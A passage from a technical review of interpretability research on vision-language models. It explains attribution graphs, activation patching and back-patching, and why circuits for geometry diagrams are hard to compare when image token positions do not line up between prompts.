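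Their interventions are more systematic than those on Gemma. They added random noise to the features on the most important paths, over 1,000 icons in each of three groups. At one noise level, disturbing the features that carried half of the total influence reduced the probability of the right label about sevenfold. The same noise on randomly chosen features had an effect several orders of magnitude smaller. But the circuits are not very sparse, because each transcoder keeps 1,024 features active, more than the 768 dimensions of CLIP's residual stream. The researchers also average activations over all patches, which removes information about where in the icon a feature was active.

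Ding and colleagues also automated the labelling. A language model listed what was visible in each icon, and a program matched each feature to the words whose presence best predicted its activity. People agreed with the resulting category (such as colour, object or text) in 84.6% of 319 clear cases. To avoid misleading labels, the program allowed only words for things present in the icon being analysed. This rule would also hide unexpected associations. For example, the program could not have labelled a feature "space shuttle" on the picture of Mars.

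In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) instead look for vision-transformer circuits made of connections between whole components. As of October 2026, no published study seems to have joined a graph of the encoder to a graph of the language model at the image tokens.

### Larger models and image generation

Recent work on larger VLMs has mostly used SAEs or probes instead of attribution graphs. *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* (2026) steered Qwen3-VL 8B with sets of SAE features and found, on five datasets, that combining sets caused interference between them. Labelling features one at a time, as in the Gemma graphs, wouldn't reveal such interference. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) compares SAE features of a language model before and after it learns to process images. One of its three models is built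 on Llama 3.1 8B. This comparison can identify features that changed during that training, but not the steps from a particular picture to an answer.

In June 2026, *DifFRACT* adapted attribution graphs to FLUX.1, which generates pictures from text by removing noise in several steps. Each graph explains one feature at one position and one denoising step, because there is no output token to explain. A graph for a feature in the image takes about 40 minutes to build on an H100 and initially has around 10,000 nodes. Merging nodes for the same feature at different positions reduces this number about tenfold, but can hide effects that cancel out. The researchers tested ten interventions by generating pictures with and without each change and asking people to label the results without knowing which was which. The graphs also reproduced a known pattern, in which the text prompt matters most in the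 early denoising steps and the emerging picture matters more later.

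## A diagram with a word problem: where image and text positions do not match

The sea otter graph explains one answer about one picture. To learn how a model handles a whole type of visual problem, researchers usually have to compare many prompts and decide which token positions correspond. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, did this under controlled conditions. They gave three open VLMs (Qwen2-VL 7B, Pixtral 12B and Gemma 3 12B) five tasks, each in a text version and an image version:

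| Task | Text version | Image version |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | A list of seven objects | A generated picture of objects |
| Arithmetic | A calculation such as "56 + 14" | The calculation in black on white |
| Order of colours | A description of four coloured objects in a row | A computer-generated scene |
| Factual recall | The name of a person or landmark | A photograph |
| Sentiment | A short description of a scene | A generated picture |

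Each prompt has three parts. The data is the text or picture that contains the information. The query is the question about it, worded almost identically in both versions. The last token position is where the model begins its answer.

The researchers scored every attention head and MLP neuron at every position, using a form of attribution patching that averages the gradient over five steps between a prompt and its counterfactual. They then averaged the scores over prompts. This requires positions to line up across prompts, so they discarded prompts that didn't fit a template. For factual recall, "Consider" plus the name had to be exactly five tokens long. They cut scene descriptions to 20 tokens and dropped any that were shorter. In the colour task, they left out the objects' shapes, because words such as "sphere" vary in token count, and kept only single-token colours. Pixtral had 472 text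 prompts for this task and the other two models had 1,865 each, apparently because Pixtral's tokenizer splits more colour names.

Answers had to be single words, but some still took several tokens because all three models split numbers into digits. For these, the researchers scored only the first token and made sure it differed between the prompt and its counterfactual.

### Comparing a sentence with a picture

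For each model and task, Nikankin and colleagues took the smallest text and image circuits with a faithfulness above 80%. Both versions contain the query and the last position, so these were easy to match. The data positions were harder because no single image token corresponds to "banana" in a list of words. For the data positions, the researchers therefore compared only which heads and neurons the circuits used, ignoring where they were used. A neuron that mattered at the third word and at the 140th image token counted as shared.

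They measured overlap as the share of components that two circuits have in common (intersection over union, or IoU), corrected for chance:

$$\text{normalised overlap} = \frac{\text{IoU} - \text{IoU}_{\text{random}}}{1 - \text{IoU}_{\text{random}}}$$

For example, if two circuits overlap by 30% and random circuits of the same sizes overlap by 20%, the normalised overlap is 12.5%.

The researchers also swapped corresponding parts of the text and image circuits, such as the query part, and measured faithfulness again.

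| Part of the prompt | Average normalised overlap | Faithfulness after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Near zero | Falls to the level of random components |
| Query | 12% | Stays high |
| Last position | 38% | Stays high |

The query parts share few components but can replace each other, like the circuits for rare and common words that Bayat Makou and colleagues compared.

The data parts can't replace each other, even in a lenient swap that ignored position and kept a component active at every data position if it mattered at one. The models seem to process a picture and an equivalent text through components with different functions. But because the comparison ignores position, it can't show what a component does at a particular place in the picture.

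### Back-patching

Nikankin and colleagues then looked at why the models usually did better on text. For each image token, they found the most similar text token in the matching prompt at the same layer, then averaged these similarities over the image. The average rose with depth, but by the layers where it was high, later positions had already received much of the information they used from the image tokens.

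They therefore tried back-patching. They ran the model once, saved the image tokens' activations from later layers, and inserted them at earlier layers in a second run. Each image token received its own later activation, so they did not need to match positions between prompts. For counting in Gemma 3 12B, the best results came from moving activations from around layer 36 to around layer 5.

Accuracy on the image versions rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points (range 0.3 to 17.8), which closed about 32% of the gap to the text versions. On 3,000 questions from VQAv2, a standard dataset of questions about pictures, the three models gained between 3.2 and 4.6 points. The researchers tried many combinations of layers and report the best one for each model and task, so part of the gain may come from this selection.

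Back-patching also gives the model extra processing, which could help by itself. As a control, the researchers applied it to the text prompts, and the gains were smaller than on the image prompts in roughly 79% of cases. Repeating it on the image prompts nearly always reduced accuracy, which also suggests that extra processing alone isn't enough to improve accuracy.

The gain is better established than its explanation, late alignment. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) reports much earlier alignment in Gemma. Its method generates an image whose representation at a chosen layer matches that of a word such as "Jupiter", and the images resemble the concept starting at layer 1. This shows that images and words can match early, but an image generated to match a word may match it more closely than an ordinary photograph would.

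Nikankin and colleagues left out more complex visual reasoning because open models struggled with it, which would have made the circuits less meaningful. A geometry problem is hard to analyse for other reasons, even when the model can solve it.

### A triangle on a grid

Take an invented problem. A diagram shows a right triangle ABC whose legs have the labels 6 and 8, and the text asks, "How long is AB?" AB is the hypotenuse, so the answer is 10. In Gemma 3, the image tokens form a 16 by 16 grid, and each covers 56 by 56 pixels of the picture. Counting row by row from the top left, a label centred $x$ pixels from the left and $y$ pixels from the top belongs to image token

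$$p = 16 \left\lfloor \frac{y}{56} \right\rfloor + \left\lfloor \frac{x}{56} \right\rfloor + 1$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. If the 8 is at $x = 420$ and $y = 812$, it belongs to token 232. Moving it 56 pixels to the right puts it at token 233, and moving it 56 pixels down puts it at token 248. Near the edge of a cell, a shift of a few pixels is enough to change the token.

Suppose a second diagram has legs of 5 and 12, so the answer is 13. Its triangle has a different shape, its labels are in different places, and token 232 covers a blank area. Copying the activation at token 232 from the second diagram into the first replaces the activation for a number with one for a blank area. If the answer changes, it may be because the model no longer has one of the side lengths, so we learn little about how it uses that length.

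This mistake is easier to miss in diagrams than in text, where an extra token makes the sentence visibly longer. Both diagrams have 256 image tokens, so the patch runs without any sign of a mismatch. Averaging over a collection of triangles has the same problem, because token 232 might contain a label in one diagram, part of a line in another and nothing in a third. Adding up scores over all image tokens avoids this, but opposite effects can then cancel, as they do in text circuits that ignore position.

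The text and the answer add more mismatches:

- **Quantities move between text and picture.** *MathVerse* (2024) provides six versions of each geometry problem. Some state the measurements in the text, others write them on the diagram, and one puts the whole question into the picture. The length of a side can therefore belong to a text token in one prompt and an image token in the next. *Plane Geometry Problem Solving with Multi-modal Reasoning* (2025), a survey, adds that many benchmark problems can be solved from the text alone.
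- **The wording varies in length.** A schema can match the parts of the question if they come in the same order, but it doesn't cover the picture.
- **Answers can share their first token.** In a model that splits numbers into digits, 10 and 13 both begin with "1", so a score for the first token can't distinguish them.
- **The model may write out its reasoning.** It might read the 8 many tokens before it gives the answer, and at a different point each time. Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, found that two of their three VLMs often listed the coordinates of points in a scatter plot before calculating with them.

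The model also has to solve the problem reliably, because patching is easiest to interpret when the model answers both prompts correctly. A shift from one answer to the other then has a clear meaning. *CVIF* (Kang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a common failure on geometry diagrams, in which a model reads a label but doesn't connect it to the right lines. In one example, the later layers attend mainly to the letter B and nearby symbols, and the model doesn't identify which angle at B measures 43 degrees.

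### What a single prompt still allows

Despite these mismatches, a researcher can still draw an attribution graph for one triangle problem. The graph might show features for 6 and 8 at the image tokens leading to features for 10. It would have the same limits as the graph of the unfinished sum in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*. Damianos and colleagues traced individual caption words and report that nouns and adjectives depended on a small part of the picture.

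That may not hold for geometry. *LatentGeo* (2026) examines four geometry problems individually, removing and inserting pieces of the picture to measure which ones influence the output. For Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the influential pieces were scattered and often included the background. An attribution graph for such a model could have many weak paths from all over the picture.

The trouble starts when an analysis combines or compares prompts:

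| Analysis | What has to match | Triangle problems with varied diagrams |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution graph of one problem | Nothing | Possible |
| Patching between two diagrams | Image tokens with the same role | Needs a suitable pair or matching by hand |
| Task circuit from scores averaged by position | Every position in the dataset | Misleading without a way to match regions |
| Comparing or merging graphs | Nodes with the same role | Needs matching by feature or by hand |

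As of October 2026, no published study seems to have found a task-level circuit for geometry problems with varied diagrams, or to have reported a failed attempt. The claim that these problems are hard to analyse this way is an inference from what patching and averaging require. Studies of simpler pictures show how much the available remedies help.

### Keeping the layout fixed

The simplest remedy is to draw everything in the same place. A triangle with legs of 3 and 4 has the same shape as one with legs of 6 and 8, so a researcher can reuse the drawing and change only the labels. All four labels are single digits, and the answers, 5 and 10, begin with different tokens. Patching token 232 now replaces an 8 with a 4.

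Of the studies discussed here, *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (Niu, Zhu and Che, 2026) comes closest to the triangle problem. It used fixed layouts to study how Qwen2.5-VL 7B and InternVL3.5 8B read values from bar charts. The researchers generated 500 charts with made-up bar names, and the models read about 97% of the values correctly. When they changed a word in the question, they chose a replacement with the same number of tokens. For each chart region, they selected every image token whose cell overlapped that region, using a 48 by 48 grid for Qwen and a 16 by 16 grid for InternVL. They kept only pairs of prompts that both models answered correctly.

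They also scored complete answers. For an answer $a$ with tokens $a_1, \dots, a_T$ and an input $x$, the score is

$$S_x(a) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(a_t \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

In the triangle example, this solves the problem of the shared first digit. The probability of "1" appears in the scores of both 10 and 13, so it cancels when we subtract one score from the other, leaving how much more likely "0" is than "3" after "1".

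To measure a patch's effect, Niu and colleagues subtracted the score of the counterfactual answer from the score of the original one, then calculated how much of the gap in this value between the two prompts the patch restored, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (complete restoration). In one test, the prompts differed only in the height of a bar, by one tick on the axis. Patching the image tokens around the changed top restored 0.78 in Qwen and 0.94 in InternVL. Patching the unchanged body of the bar restored only 0.33 and 0.49, although it covered more than twice as many tokens. Because the body looks the same in both charts, its effect suggests that the vision encoder had spread information about the height to neighbouring tokens.

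In another experiment, Niu and colleagues tested whether the models could combine two quantities from different pictures, as a triangle problem combines two sides. Suppose a bar shows 20. One modified chart raises the bar to 25, and another doubles the axis scale, so the unchanged bar now shows 40. The researchers ran each model on the original chart but inserted the bar's activations from the first modified chart and the axis's activations from the second. A model that combines them should answer 50, which neither modified chart shows. InternVL preferred the combined answer in 99.6% of 500 cases and Qwen in 90.8%. These cases came from the 4,903 of 10,000 chart sets on which both models answered all four charts correctly.

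Niu and colleagues acknowledge that they used only synthetic vertical bar charts and excluded failures. Their experiments locate the relevant positions and layers but do not identify the heads, neurons or features responsible.

If every diagram has the same layout, the circuit found may also apply only to that layout. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small's circuits for subject-verb agreement hardly overlapped between two groups of templates, and concludes that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task. Similarly, a circuit found with an upright triangle might not explain the answer when the triangle lies on its side. As the swaps between text and image circuits showed, low overlap doesn't establish whether a circuit will work on another layout, so a researcher would have to test it there.

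Real pictures can provide matching pairs too. *V-SEAM* (2025) edits one object, attribute or relation in an existing picture, then averages the effects of patching by layer and component type. Positions need to match only between a picture and its edited copy. A researcher could edit a textbook diagram the same way, by painting a 4 over the 8. *Plane Geometry Problem Solving with Multi-modal Reasoning* mentions another possible source, the DynaMath benchmark, which generates several diagrams with different answers for one text. The text positions match, but the labels may move from one diagram to another.

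*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the same picture for both runs, so positions always match. In one run, it adds enough random noise to all the image tokens to reduce accuracy to chance, then restores one component at a time. The noise removes everything the picture shows, so for the triangle this method couldn't distinguish a component that carries the 8 from one that carries the shape.

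### Naming regions by their role

If the layout has to vary, a researcher can mark the regions that play the same role. Tartaglini and colleagues did this for scatter plots in which a dot moves. They replaced the rows and columns of image tokens that contained the dot in either plot, so the patch removed the old dot and inserted the new one. At the start of the vision encoder, this changed the answer as expected in every case. In deeper layers, the dot's tokens mattered less, and replacing the whole layer worked better than replacing only the dot's tokens or only the others.

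Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026), in *Who Is Left of Whom?*, found the same limitation inside the language model. They asked VLMs whether one object was to the left or right of another (or above or below it), then patched in activations from a picture with the two objects exchanged. The table gives the share of answers that flipped, averaged over layers:

| Image tokens patched | LLaVA-1.6 | InternVL3.5 | Pixtral |
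|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62.9% | 69.1% | 51.2% |
| The objects and the rows or columns they are in | 34.0% | 11.6% | 5.1% |

The image region that contains an object holds only part of the model's information about that object. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) cites earlier work that found spatial information spread over all the image tokens. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) intervenes at every token position for a similar reason. A box around the 8 in the diagram would probably miss some of the model's information about the side labelled 8.

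Regions also don't fit the schemas that Haklay and colleagues use for text, because those schemas consist of consecutive tokens in a fixed order. A large label might cover image tokens 232, 233, 248 and 249, which are not all consecutive, and rotating the triangle would change the order of its sides. The averaging formula needs only a list of the tokens in each role, so researchers could extend schemas to regions if they had such lists.

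Song and colleagues show one way to average over objects of different sizes in different places. They first average the activations over all of an object's tokens, which gives one vector per object. From this they subtract the mean vector for objects that look the same, such as red circles, and then average the remainders over all objects in the same location, such as on the left. The difference between the averages for "left" and "right" is a direction in the residual stream. They also computed such directions for the words that name the objects in the question, and adding these directions to the activations at those words changed the models' answers. For triangles, "leg" and "hypotenuse" could replace "left" and "right", and the number on the label could replace the object's appearance.

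Marking thousands of regions by hand would take too long, but a method like that of Kang and colleagues could automate part of the work. A detector finds the corners in a geometry diagram, and a program uses distance and the model's earlier attention to select the image tokens near the relevant corners. The method then increases the model's attention to these tokens. This raised the diagram descriptions' F1 score, which combines accuracy and completeness, from 77.85 to 85.58 on one dataset and from 75.23 to 82.84 on another. Kang and colleagues used the method to improve answers, not to find circuits, but a similar detector could supply the regions for a circuit search.

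Another option is to patch all the image tokens together, so that positions within the two pictures do not have to match. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) did this with pairs of pictures that had different answers to the same question, including mirror images. For questions about spatial relations, Qwen3-VL 4B moved the relevant information from the image tokens to the question's tokens in the middle layers, and patching the image tokens in later layers no longer changed the answer. For open questions about what an object was, the information moved directly from the image tokens to the last position.

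This can avoid the matching problem for part of the computation. If a geometry problem uses the first route and its wording is fixed, researchers can study the later steps at the question's tokens, where positions match even though the diagrams differ. Niu and colleagues found such a step in bar charts. Restoring the legend's activations in an early layer recovered 0.97 of the original preference in Qwen. When they also reset the words in the question that name the series (the group of bars with one colour), the recovered fraction fell to 0.54.

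The route can change with the prompt, though. When Salazar and colleagues listed the possible answers in the prompt for object recognition, more of the information went through the question's tokens. Blocking the direct route also made the model use the route through the question's tokens, so an intervention may reveal a backup route that the model doesn't normally use. Researchers would have to check the route for each type of geometry problem.

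### Matching by feature

A transcoder or SAE feature for "8" is the same feature at any image token, so researchers can compare two diagrams by their lists of active features. This comparison requires features that respond to particular objects in a picture, and *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* reports such SAE features. *Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026) provides related evidence about directions involved in reading text in images. Directions found on one dataset also worked on two others, so they don't seem to depend on the layout of particular pictures.

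A list of features can leave out which number belongs to which side. Suppose two right triangles both have the labels 6 and 10, and the text asks for the third side. The answer is 8 if 10 is the hypotenuse and about 11.7 if 10 is a leg. Both diagrams could activate the same features for 6 and 10, and the list would distinguish them only if the dictionary also had a feature such as "10 on the hypotenuse". Kang and colleagues report that models often fail to connect a number to its side.

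Combining features with regions would preserve more of this information. A researcher could record which features are active around each side and compare the legs and the hypotenuse separately. A sensible first study would use a single drawing and fixed wording, vary the labels, and search for the heads and neurons that matter regardless of position in the picture. Running the resulting circuit on rotated and shifted triangles would then measure how much of it depends on the original layout.
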